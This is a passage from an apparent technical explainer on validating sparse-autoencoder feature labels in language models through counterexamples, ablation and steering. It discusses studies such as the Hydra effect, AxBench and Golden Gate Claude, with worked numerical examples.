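The search stopped early once it had three of each, and Gemini then judged the feature on all the evidence. One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on a passage about working out how many stickers Jane has left, which begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers". It didn't fire on a paraphrase with the same solution but no first-person narration, though it did fire on "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply." The feature seems to detect a style in which someone describes their own careful procedure.

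Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations in all, up to 20 features at a time in the counterexample stage.

| Models | Configurations | Candidates sensitive to tokens | Tested with counterexamples | Judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek (main tests) | 14 | 45–90% | 248 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 67–83% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 2, two sizes | 4 | 43–56% | 80 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, other ranking methods | 2 | 95–96% | 9 | 0 |

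They also forced three of the features to high values while the model answered test questions. Accuracy on a mathematics contest stayed the same for one feature and fell for the other two, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell for all three. They treat this as weak evidence, because making a model produce a word like "wait" can change its score even if the feature has nothing to do with reasoning.

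They explain the results by arguing that the penalty on activation favours simple cues. Suppose the penalty reduces every feature's activation by 1, with a minimum of zero. A cue such as "wait" that has a strength of 4 in a single direction keeps a strength of 3. If the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength but is spread evenly over 64 directions, each has a strength of 4/√64 = 0.5, and the penalty removes them all. This simplified model shows how an SAE could keep the cue and lose the rest of the reasoning.

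None of the 374 features passed, which is strong evidence against the reasoning labels but less conclusive than it sounds. Three counterexamples from a determined search prove that a feature makes mistakes, but not that it makes them often. Because no feature passed, the results also can't show that the procedure would recognise a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread across many features, which a test of single features wouldn't detect.

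Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning text plans a review of a novel, starting with the author's objectives and moving on to the themes, which many people would call reasoning. Another text, which supposedly does contain reasoning, was rewritten from a passage in which someone thinks through recent advances in AI. The rewritten version flatly states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, and it's not obvious that any reasoning is left in it.

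### Borderline inputs

Testing a feature on chosen text resembles calling a function with chosen arguments, but the right answer is harder to determine for a feature. If `sub_401580` pads rows as the BMP format requires, a width of 5 must give 16 bytes. A function named `crc32` must match a public standard on every input, so a single wrong output means either the name or the program is wrong. Even an undocumented private function usually has callers that fail if it returns the wrong number.

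A feature has no such specification. Nobody trained the model or the SAE to detect the Golden Gate Bridge, so nothing determines whether the feature should fire on a toy replica of the bridge or on plans for a bridge that was never built. Later layers can also use an activation of any size, so a weak response to the toy may be neither right nor wrong.

Borderline cases are common. When GPT-4o rated about 288,000 texts for FADE, it rated the concept as clearly present in 19,716 and partly present in 24,766. FADE discards the partial cases because it treats a concept as either present or absent. Raters also disagree most about these cases. The smaller GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 45 percent of them, compared with 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept.

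Vague labels are harder to check. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 labels contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might be better than English for writing labels.

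A researcher can write down how to treat borderline cases before running the test, for example by deciding that toy bridges count and unbuilt ones don't. This makes the test fair, but the rule comes from the researcher, not the network. If the feature fails the test, the researcher can change the label to fit the results, as Gemini did when it described the sticker feature as detecting a style. The researcher then needs to test the new label on new inputs.

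## Checking a feature label by removing the feature

Testing a feature on chosen inputs shows when it fires, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs. The simplest way is ablation, which removes the feature's contribution.

### Choosing what to put in its place

The researcher runs the model on a text and records the score it gives each possible next token. In a second run on the same text, the researcher pauses at the layer the SAE reads, calculates the feature's activation, changes the residual stream, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The difference between the two sets of scores is the measured effect.

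There are three common ways to change the stream:

zero: new stream = stream − activation × decoder vector

mean: new stream = stream − (activation − average activation) × decoder vector

resampled: new stream = stream − (activation − activation on another text) × decoder vector

Take the toy feature with an activation of 2.5 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), in a stream of (2, −1, 3). Zero ablation subtracts (1.5, 0, 2) and leaves (0.5, −1, 1). Suppose the model scores the token "Golden" by multiplying the stream by (1, 0, 0.5), with no layers in between. The score falls from 3.5 to 1, so each unit of activation is worth one point. The other replacements give different answers:

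| Replacement | New activation | Change in the score of "Golden" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.5 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.002 | −2.498 |
| Average over texts about San Francisco | 2 | −0.5 |
| Value from one other text | 1 | −1.5 |
| Value from a different text | 4 | +1.5 |

The feature's average activation over ordinary text is close to zero because the feature rarely fires. Replacing its activation with the average over texts about San Francisco leaves most of the feature in place, so the ablation only measures the effect of how this text's activation differs from that average. If the feature had the same activation on all of those texts, mean ablation would show no effect, even if the model couldn't answer any of them without the feature.

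Resampling always uses a value that the feature really takes, but the result depends on where the value came from. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, resampled the outputs of whole attention layers from 15 other prompts and found large differences between prompts, so they averaged the results. A researcher can also take the value from a closely matched text, which turns the removal into a swap. Setting the value to zero suits SAE features better than whole layers, because a feature is already zero at most tokens, while a layer may never output all zeros. Using zero also leaves nothing to adjust, which is the reason *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives for using ablation.

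Subtracting too much can inflate the effect of removing a feature. In the toy example, the stream contains 3.6 units along the feature's decoder direction, but the feature supplied only 2.5 of them. The rest comes from other features that overlap with it, so erasing the whole direction would lower the score by 3.6. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an early run that erased the whole direction and a later one that subtracted only the feature's own contribution.

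If the researcher replaces the stream with the SAE's rebuilt version minus one feature, the SAE's own error in rebuilding the stream also changes the scores. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this problem by comparing the rebuilt versions with and without the feature.

### What should get worse, and what shouldn't

If the model uses a feature as its label suggests, removing the feature should harm behaviour that needs the concept and leave other behaviour alone. Removing the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature should lower the score of "Golden" after "The name of the red suspension bridge from San Francisco to Marin is the", but barely change the score of "Brooklyn" after a similar sentence about New York. If "San Francisco landmarks" is the better label, answers about Alcatraz should also get worse, so a researcher should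 test those too.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, combines both halves of the prediction in one ratio:

specificity = fall in the target output / average change in the other outputs

If the target falls by 0.8 and the other outputs change by 0.02 on average, the specificity is 40. A value near 1 means that removing the feature changed the target about as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

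Removing almost any strongly active feature does some damage, so the experiment also needs controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* compares each feature with three others that match its firing rate and average activation. It also uses one part of the text to choose each feature's concept and another part to test it.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Removing a part can have exactly the selective effect that its label predicts even when the label is wrong. The best-known demonstration is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a computer chip that engineers already understood, to see whether those methods would reveal how it works.

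They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by looking at what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording tested every transistor in a similar way, one at a time. They forced the transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, instead of removing it. Then they started each game and checked whether the system drew the first frame.

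| Games that failed to draw a frame | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, and none of them is specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording call conclusions such as "this is a Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading".

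Suppose one transistor helps carry a 1 from the fourth bit to the fifth when the chip adds two numbers, and only Donkey Kong, of the games tested, needs this carry before its first frame. Breaking the transistor will stop Donkey Kong every time and never stop Space Invaders, but "Donkey Kong transistor" is still the wrong name. An engineer who uses that name would expect a fourth game to run even if it needs the carry, while one who calls the transistor "carry from bit four" can predict that any game that needs the carry will fail.

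This mistake was easy to make because the experiment compared only three games, simulated only their first moments, and recorded only whether a frame appeared. A transistor stuck on can also send wrong signals to parts of the chip that don't otherwise depend on it, so a failure doesn't prove that the game depended on the transistor working normally. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which code the processor was running, ideally so that it performed the same operation at every step.

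More evidence of a similar kind might not have helped. They also found transistors whose switching rate varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, but they knew that none of the five they displayed was directly related to brightness.

The same thing happens when an analyst disables a function in a program. A crash shows that the caller needs the function, but not why, as with forcing `sub_401580` to return 0. If the analyst disabled `malloc` while testing only the "Open picture" command, the command would fail, although `malloc` isn't specific to pictures. Analysts don't conclude that `malloc` handles pictures, because they can read what it does. Interpretability researchers usually have a much vaguer idea of what a feature computes, so they have to rely more on their choice of tasks.

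### When removal does very little

When part of a language model is removed, other parts often compensate, though nobody designed them to. This rarely happens in a program unless a programmer has written a fallback for the missing function.

McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. First, they calculated how much the layer's output directly adds to the score of the model's top answer. Then they ablated the layer and measured how far that score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

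In their examples, later layers made up for part of the lost contribution. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than it had in the original run. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

Suppose an attention layer adds 3 points to the right answer's score, a later attention layer adds 1, and the MLPs subtract 1, for a total of 3. After the researcher removes the first layer, the later one adds 2.5 and the MLPs subtract only 0.5, for a total of 2. The measured effect is a drop of 1 point, even though the removed layer had added 3.

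This model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training and would otherwise be an obvious explanation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later studied the effect in single attention heads and found that the repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

These experiments removed layers and heads, which are much larger than SAE features, but the same kind of compensation could hide a feature's effect. So could a second feature that carries nearly the same information. A small effect is therefore evidence that the model can produce nearly the same output on those texts without the feature. It doesn't refute a label that describes when the feature fires, or show that the model doesn't use the feature when it is present.

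Removing likely substitutes together can reveal an effect that removing only one of them hides. Hoang and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-2B. In one task, a prompt pairs sets of words with answers, such as "produce" and "smell" with "find", and the model has to spot the set among irrelevant words. They selected features active on at least 90 percent of the examples. Removing nine of these at once from one SAE cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6 percent on average. Across four tasks and three types of SAE, removing the selected features always lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones, though the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

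### Features that were never on

An ablation also has no effect if the feature was already at zero. Bal found this happening in a tiny network where the right answers were known.

The network compresses 32 made-up features into 8 numbers and learned to represent 22 of the features well. Bal trained SAEs on those 8 numbers and matched each of the 22 features to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction. Researchers often treat a close match as a successful recovery. Bal then gave the network inputs containing only one of the 22 features at a time and ablated the matching SAE feature.

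The median specificity was about 169 with a good SAE. It was zero with a deliberately poor one because 17 of the 22 matched features never fired when they should have. The paper's headline figure of 77 percent comes from this result, but the abstract describes it as a share of the features that passed the usual standard for a match, a similarity of at least 0.90. According to the body of the paper, only one of the 17 passed. When Bal reran the experiment with stricter controls on the computation, 3 of the 18 features that passed in the poor SAE never fired, as did 2 of the 22 that passed in the good one.

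The two failures in the good SAE were nearly perfect matches, with similarities above 0.999. The network had stored two real features along one line, pointing in opposite directions. The SAE learned a single feature for that line, and because its encoder set negative values to zero, the learned feature fired for one of the real features and never for the other. Bal's matching method ignored the sign, so it counted both real features as recovered.

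Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only 7 had a match, even with the standard lowered to 0.5, and one of those never fired on texts about its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but the one that never fired shows why researchers should report how often a feature was active alongside any ablation result. An effect of zero means something different for a feature with an activation of 10 than for one that was off.

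### Removing features for single words

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent ablation studies. It used features whose labels are hard to dispute because each feature responds to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". The researchers surveyed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of SAE, where a family is a group of SAEs that share a training recipe.

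The researchers selected features whose decoder vectors pointed unusually clearly towards one token's vector. They ran each model on 4,096 passages of web text, set each selected feature's activation to zero wherever it was active, and measured how the corresponding token's score changed. As controls, they removed other features of similar strength at the same positions.

They tested every available layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, plus one layer of GPT-2 small. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing the single-word features lowered their tokens' scores significantly more than removing the controls did.

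| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change, single-word features | Median change, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
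| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.0012 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0 |

The effects are reliable, but most are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about a quarter of one percent if the other scores stay the same. The typical effect is large only in Llama, at about 31 percent. Some features have much larger effects than the median. Of the features for numbers and digits, 58 percent changed their token's score by more than 0.1, compared with 13 percent of those for ordinary nouns.

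These features mostly fire when their word has just appeared, but the test is also narrow in that it measures only the score for the same word coming next. A model might rely on its "triangle" feature to predict "inequality", and this test would not detect that.

The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. In the Gemma-2-2B SAEs, removing features from the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times more than removing them from the first quarter. Removing early features did more to disrupt what later layers represented, so a researcher who looks only at the output could underrate an early feature.

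Cho and colleagues mainly conclude that the result depends on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", changed the token's score by −0.38 with one SAE and −2.72 with another. The two SAE families agreed much better on code and mathematical tokens than on common function words.

The researchers' contrast between GemmaScope and LlamaScope is less secure. When they ablated a feature and read off its token's rank at the same layer, the rank stayed roughly the same for 96 to 98 percent of LlamaScope features, compared with 62 to 71 percent of GemmaScope features in the two Gemma-2 models. They take this to mean that other features make LlamaScope features redundant. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama and DeepSeek models and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so differences between the models could explain some of the gap. Llama also had the largest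 median fall in the final score, so a token can keep its rank at one layer and still end up with a much lower score.

### Testing many features at once

A significant result for a layer summarises many features, but testing features one at a time can produce many false positives. If a researcher tests 10,000 features that do nothing and accepts a 5 percent risk of error on each, about 500 will seem to have an effect.

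Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* presents a method for controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the features a researcher declares to matter. The method works like a bet against the claim that removing a feature does nothing. The stake starts at 1, and each pair of runs, one with the feature and one without, multiplies it up or down. If the claim is true, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds for any number of runs, so the researcher can stop whenever the evidence looks good enough.

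With many candidates, each stake has to grow further:

required stake = candidates / (allowed share of mistakes × features declared)

Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must predict the recipient in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". With a 5 percent limit on false discoveries, the method found six features. By the formula, each of the six stakes must have reached at least 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297. Knockoffs, an established alternative, found none on the same data. Five of the six features had published labels that fit the task.

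The test doesn't refute the other 83 candidates, because their effects may be small or something else may do the same job when they are removed. For the six that passed, the test shows that removing them has an effect, but not how large the effect is or why it occurs.

Ranking features by the size of their effect can mislead because transformers have massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than all the others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing a feature from GPT-2 raised its prediction error by 0.0966 on average for the 50 features with the largest effects. When the ranking left out the 2.3 percent of features most closely aligned with massive activations, the average for the new top 50 was 0.0130. A researcher who started from the largest effects in GPT-2 would therefore mostly have been studying massive activations.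 In Gemma-2-9B the difference was small (0.0180 and 0.0152).

### The same removal in different contexts

A label may be right even if removing the feature has a different effect each time. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time across many prompts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed, to see whether removing a given feature shifted the scores in a consistent direction, such as always lowering "France" and raising "Japan".

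They borrowed the distinction between values and pointers from programming. Some features seemed to act like values, holding a fixed piece of information such as which country a city is in. Others seemed to act like pointers, helping with an operation on whatever the prompt supplied, such as copying a word.

The pointer-like features came from the joint ablations. Counting a feature once for each task and SAE, there were 239 cases. The effect of removal had one consistent direction in only three of them and a small number of directions in another three. The effects were scattered in 74 cases, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined. Single directions were also rare among the value-like features, appearing in 25 of the roughly 10,600 that had enough data. About 19 percent of those 10,600 showed some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.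 All the results come from one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

The scatter makes sense for a feature that helps with copying. Removing the feature should lower the score of "apple" when the prompt contains "apple", and of "car" when the prompt contains "car". A researcher who looked at one prompt might label the feature "apple", for much the same reason that someone might name a transistor after Donkey Kong. If the label is "copies an earlier word", we can predict that removing the feature will lower the score of whichever word the model should copy, whatever the prompt. Similarly, disabling `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory, makes different data go missing on every call, but the function's name is still correct.

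## Checking a feature label by steering

Ablation shows what a model does without a feature. In steering, the researcher instead raises the feature's activation, or fixes it at a chosen value, and checks whether the labelled concept appears in the output.

The best-known case is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for a limited time with this feature amplified. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. In a blog post of the same title, Willison asked it for pet pelican names, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which supposedly suited the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* reports that, with enough amplification, the model answered as if it were the physical bridge.

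These replies leave little doubt that the feature can make the model write about the bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the researchers pinned the feature at ten times its normal maximum. It also argues that Anthropic's own automated rating classes the median text on which the feature fires as irrelevant to the bridge, and it compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues reported that the strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. The label therefore describes the feature's strongest activations much better than the rest.

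### Strength, position and controls

There are two common ways to steer:

add: new stream = stream + strength × decoder vector

fix: new stream = stream + (chosen value − activation) × decoder vector

Adding raises the feature by the same amount everywhere, while fixing sets it to the same value everywhere. Zero ablation fixes the feature at 0.

The toy feature from earlier has an activation of 2.5 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), in a stream of (2, −1, 3). Suppose its activation never exceeds 8 on ordinary text. Fixing it at 8 changes the stream to (5.3, −1, 7.4). Fixing it at 80, ten times the maximum, gives (48.5, −1, 65). The original stream has a length of about 3.7 and the change has a length of 77.5, so the later layers receive almost nothing except this feature. Real streams are much longer vectors with many active features, so the imbalance would be smaller, but the problem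 is the same.

Researchers usually try several steering strengths, because a low one may do nothing and a high one can reduce the output to a single repeated word. The numbers aren't comparable between papers, because a strength of 10 may mean ten times the feature's own maximum activation or ten times the activation of the strongest feature at that token.

Researchers also choose whether to steer the prompt, the answer or both. If they steer every token, the feature is active even on commas and words like "the", which is another way the test differs from ordinary use.

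Any large enough change will alter the output, so the researcher needs a control that makes an equally large change in a random direction:

control stream = stream + length of the change × random vector of length 1

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran this control on Qwen 3.5-2B with a direction that separates English from Chinese text. The direction came from a statistical analysis of the model's activity, not from an SAE. On an English prompt, steering the model along this direction in layer 18 made 99.4 percent of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for random directions of the same size. In the late layers of a small Llama model, however, random directions also caused some drift between languages, so a control run on one model or layer can't replace a control run on another.

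A random direction is a fairly weak control, because it probably doesn't represent anything. Another feature's decoder vector, applied at the same strength, makes a stricter test.

### Testing labels in bulk

One striking example doesn't show how often labels pass this test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 labelled features from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They used Neuronpedia's labels. While the model followed ordinary instructions, the researchers steered with each feature, and a second language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

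score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. For each concept, the best of 14 steering strengths was chosen on half of the instructions and scored on the other half.

| Method | Average of four layers | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
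| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with Neuronpedia's label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept. The difference in means is a direction found by subtracting the model's average activity on text without the concept from its average activity on text with it.

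The last row is the most interesting for checking labels. Instead of using Neuronpedia's choice, Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best separated example texts with the concept from texts without it. These features steered no better than the original ones, although they were far better at detecting the concept. They ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 92 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the original features.

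### Detecting a concept and promoting it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some features, which they call input features, mainly track what is in the text, while others, which they call output features, mainly raise the scores of particular next tokens.

To tell them apart, the researchers list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and steer hard with the feature. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest:

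output score = probability × (1 − rank / vocabulary size), minus the same quantity without steering

For a token near the top of the ranking, this is roughly the rise in its probability.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if it were continuing text that ended in "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength turned "She saw" into a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

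The label "the word primary" correctly describes what triggers the first feature, but it fails a test that looks for "primary" in the output. That is the wrong output to look for. If a feature records that the current word is "primary", turning it on should make the model produce whatever normally follows that word. Similarly, if a function checks whether a file starts with the letters BM, forcing it to return "yes" will make the program read the file as a bitmap, not print BM.

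Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in roughly the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and both were low in between. Few features scored high on both, and those often promoted a neighbouring word. For example, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write about "lenses".

They then reran part of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

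| Test | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came before any filtering. Filtering raised the score over their own rerun by 86 percent in layer 20 and only 21 percent in layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rest. The filtered average also leaves out the features that failed, so we can learn little from it about a typical label.

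The output score tests whether a feature promotes the tokens that its own decoder vector points towards, so it doesn't check the feature's label either. In the last few layers, arithmetic nearly guarantees that the feature will promote those tokens. Researchers can use the score to predict which features will affect the output, but rankings are imperfect even for that purpose. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some random mixtures of high- and lower-ranked features steered better than the top-ranked set.

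### The same tool with different labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded to AxBench by replacing the feature labels. Wu and colleagues had already partly blamed the AxBench results on Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader topics. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users mark their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fires. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each of 11 sites.

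At several sites in Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (0.602 and 0.580 on that model), but steering still did worse than prompting. When the researchers steered with 100 random features and judged the results by Neuronpedia's labels, they got roughly the original low score.

That last result matters because it used the same kind of intervention and the same scoring. It also makes another of their explanations less likely, namely that they tuned the strength for each feature while, they say, Wu and colleagues used one value for all of them. (The AxBench paper describes tuning it for each concept.) The random features still performed poorly after tuning.

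The new labels were easier, though. Prompting scores rose with them too, probably because "baseball" is a clearer request than a typical Neuronpedia label. But on the concept rating alone, steering scored nearly as high as prompting, which it had not done with Neuronpedia's labels. Selecting features also helped, since the chosen ones scored higher than random ones even under their old labels. The output-score filter made only a modest difference.

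So the low AxBench score was largely due to which features Wu and colleagues tested and how Neuronpedia labeled them. The reply shows that steering confirms the labels of some SAE features. It doesn't show that this is true of most features, because the researchers picked the best few hundred matches from the SAE's roughly 131,000 features. They also couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method.

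Each label came from what people were writing about when the feature fired, and the steering test looked at what the model wrote when the feature was forced on. A label that passes the test therefore has support from two separate kinds of evidence.

AxBench's overall score is also the wrong measure for checking a label, because it rewards useful control of the model. The concept rating is the relevant score. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage", and this damage matters less in an experiment than in a product. In one of their examples, the user asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the steered model described Beijing. The answer scored 0 because it ignored the instruction, but it is strong evidence for the label "China".

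Even that rating needs a human to look at the outputs. When steered with a feature labelled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy". The judge gave the output 0 for the concept, which seems undeserved because hypertrophy means muscle growth. Steering with a feature labelled "equipment" turned advice about eco-friendly holidays into advice about shoes. That output also got 0, but here the score looks deserved, and the output suggests that "footwear" would be a better label.

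### Labels written from steering

Steering can supply a feature's first label as well as suggest a correction. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) labeled features this way in models that combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, with a language model that describes the image. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one feature's decoder vector at every position, and asked the language model to describe what the image highlighted.

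To test a label, the researchers had an image generator make new pictures from it, then compared the feature's activation on those pictures with its activation on ordinary photographs. This is a fair check because it measures how the feature responds to input and doesn't reuse the steering result. In Gemma 3, pictures made from steering labels activated the feature more strongly than the photographs in 67.5 percent of comparisons. The figure was 79.1 percent for labels written from the top five images, with heat maps marking where the feature was active. Showing the language model those images while also steering gave the best result, 83.8 percent.

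In a separate control on 1,000 features, steering labels won 69.1 percent of comparisons, while labels from random directions won 43.9 percent and labels from randomly substituted features won 44.8 percent. The descriptions therefore depend on the feature. Checking the unsteered model's description is also useful, because the largest version of Gemma 3 described the blank image as a stylised bird in flight even without steering.

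Steering avoided one mistake that can happen when labeling a feature from its top images, which is naming an animal when the feature responds to the background. For example, a feature for flowering branches got the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" because its top images contained birds. The label from steering described thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features where the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active parts of images. When the researchers used heat maps to show the active parts, the top-image method gave 125 of these features an animal label where steering had described a background. The number fell to 23 when they hid the inactive parts instead, so much of the problem came from how they displayed the images.

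Labels from top images also scored better when they agreed with the steering label. The agreement is informative because neither label was used to write the other, unlike the callers' names that were based on their callees' names.

### Finding a feature from activations alone

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) also shows the gap between detecting and promoting. It tests whether AI agents can find the right feature for a given concept. The agents searched SAEs with 131,072 features each, in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, by writing their own texts and measuring activations. The 20 tasks covered concepts such as cats, tax filing and the Portuguese language.

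Tan and colleagues scored each chosen feature on how well it separated texts with the concept from similar texts without it, and on steering. For steering, GPT-4o rated how strongly the concept appeared in the output, from 0 to 4, without knowing which output came from which condition:

steering score = 100 × (rating with the feature − higher control rating) / 4

The two controls were no steering and steering with a random direction of the same size, and a negative result counted as 0. The best agent scored 92.9 for separating texts, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts selected. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

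The agents could only measure activations during the search and could not steer before submitting an answer. The result therefore shows how poorly activations predict steering at least as much as it shows a weakness of the agents, which is how Tan and colleagues present it. Even the experts' features, which separated the texts almost perfectly, got little more than half the available points for steering.

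The Portuguese task shows why neither test can replace the other. The experts' feature separated the benchmark's texts perfectly, but the experts had used those same texts to choose it. It scored 85 for steering because the model switched to fluent Portuguese. One of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote an English passage about the Portuguese language, and the experts' feature activated at 33.7 on it, compared with 21.0 on a passage in Portuguese. Sol chose another feature that stayed at zero on the English passage and scored 88.8 for steering. If the label is "text in Portuguese", only the chosen inputs reveal the difference between these two features.

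A feature can also have a high steering score even if steering with it often produces broken output. For property listings, one candidate feature scored 94, but the text was repetitive or incoherent in 52.5 percent of cases. Another scored 90, and its text had these problems in 32.5 percent of cases.

### Values the system never produces

Forcing a value in a debugger has the same weakness as steering. The analyst changed the row size from 16 to 12, a value that `sub_401580` can produce. The function can't produce 13, because it only produces multiples of four, but the experiment would still work with 13 because the drawing code would run the same instructions as it does with 16.

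When a feature is steered to ten times its maximum, the later layers may respond in ways they never do on ordinary text, and the features that normally limit its effect may no longer matter. A program given an impossible value often crashes, which alerts the analyst, but a language model keeps producing tokens. The analyst can't tell from a fluent answer about a bridge that the residual stream was far outside its natural range.

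Steering results are easier to interpret when researchers report the strength as a multiple of the feature's natural maximum and include values below it. If the concept appears only at ten times the maximum, the feature's decoder vector can produce it, but the feature's natural values may never do so. The safest choice is a value that the feature had on another real input. Researchers have compared natural and extreme values for a feature that responds to unknown entities.

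## Checking a feature label by swapping values between inputs

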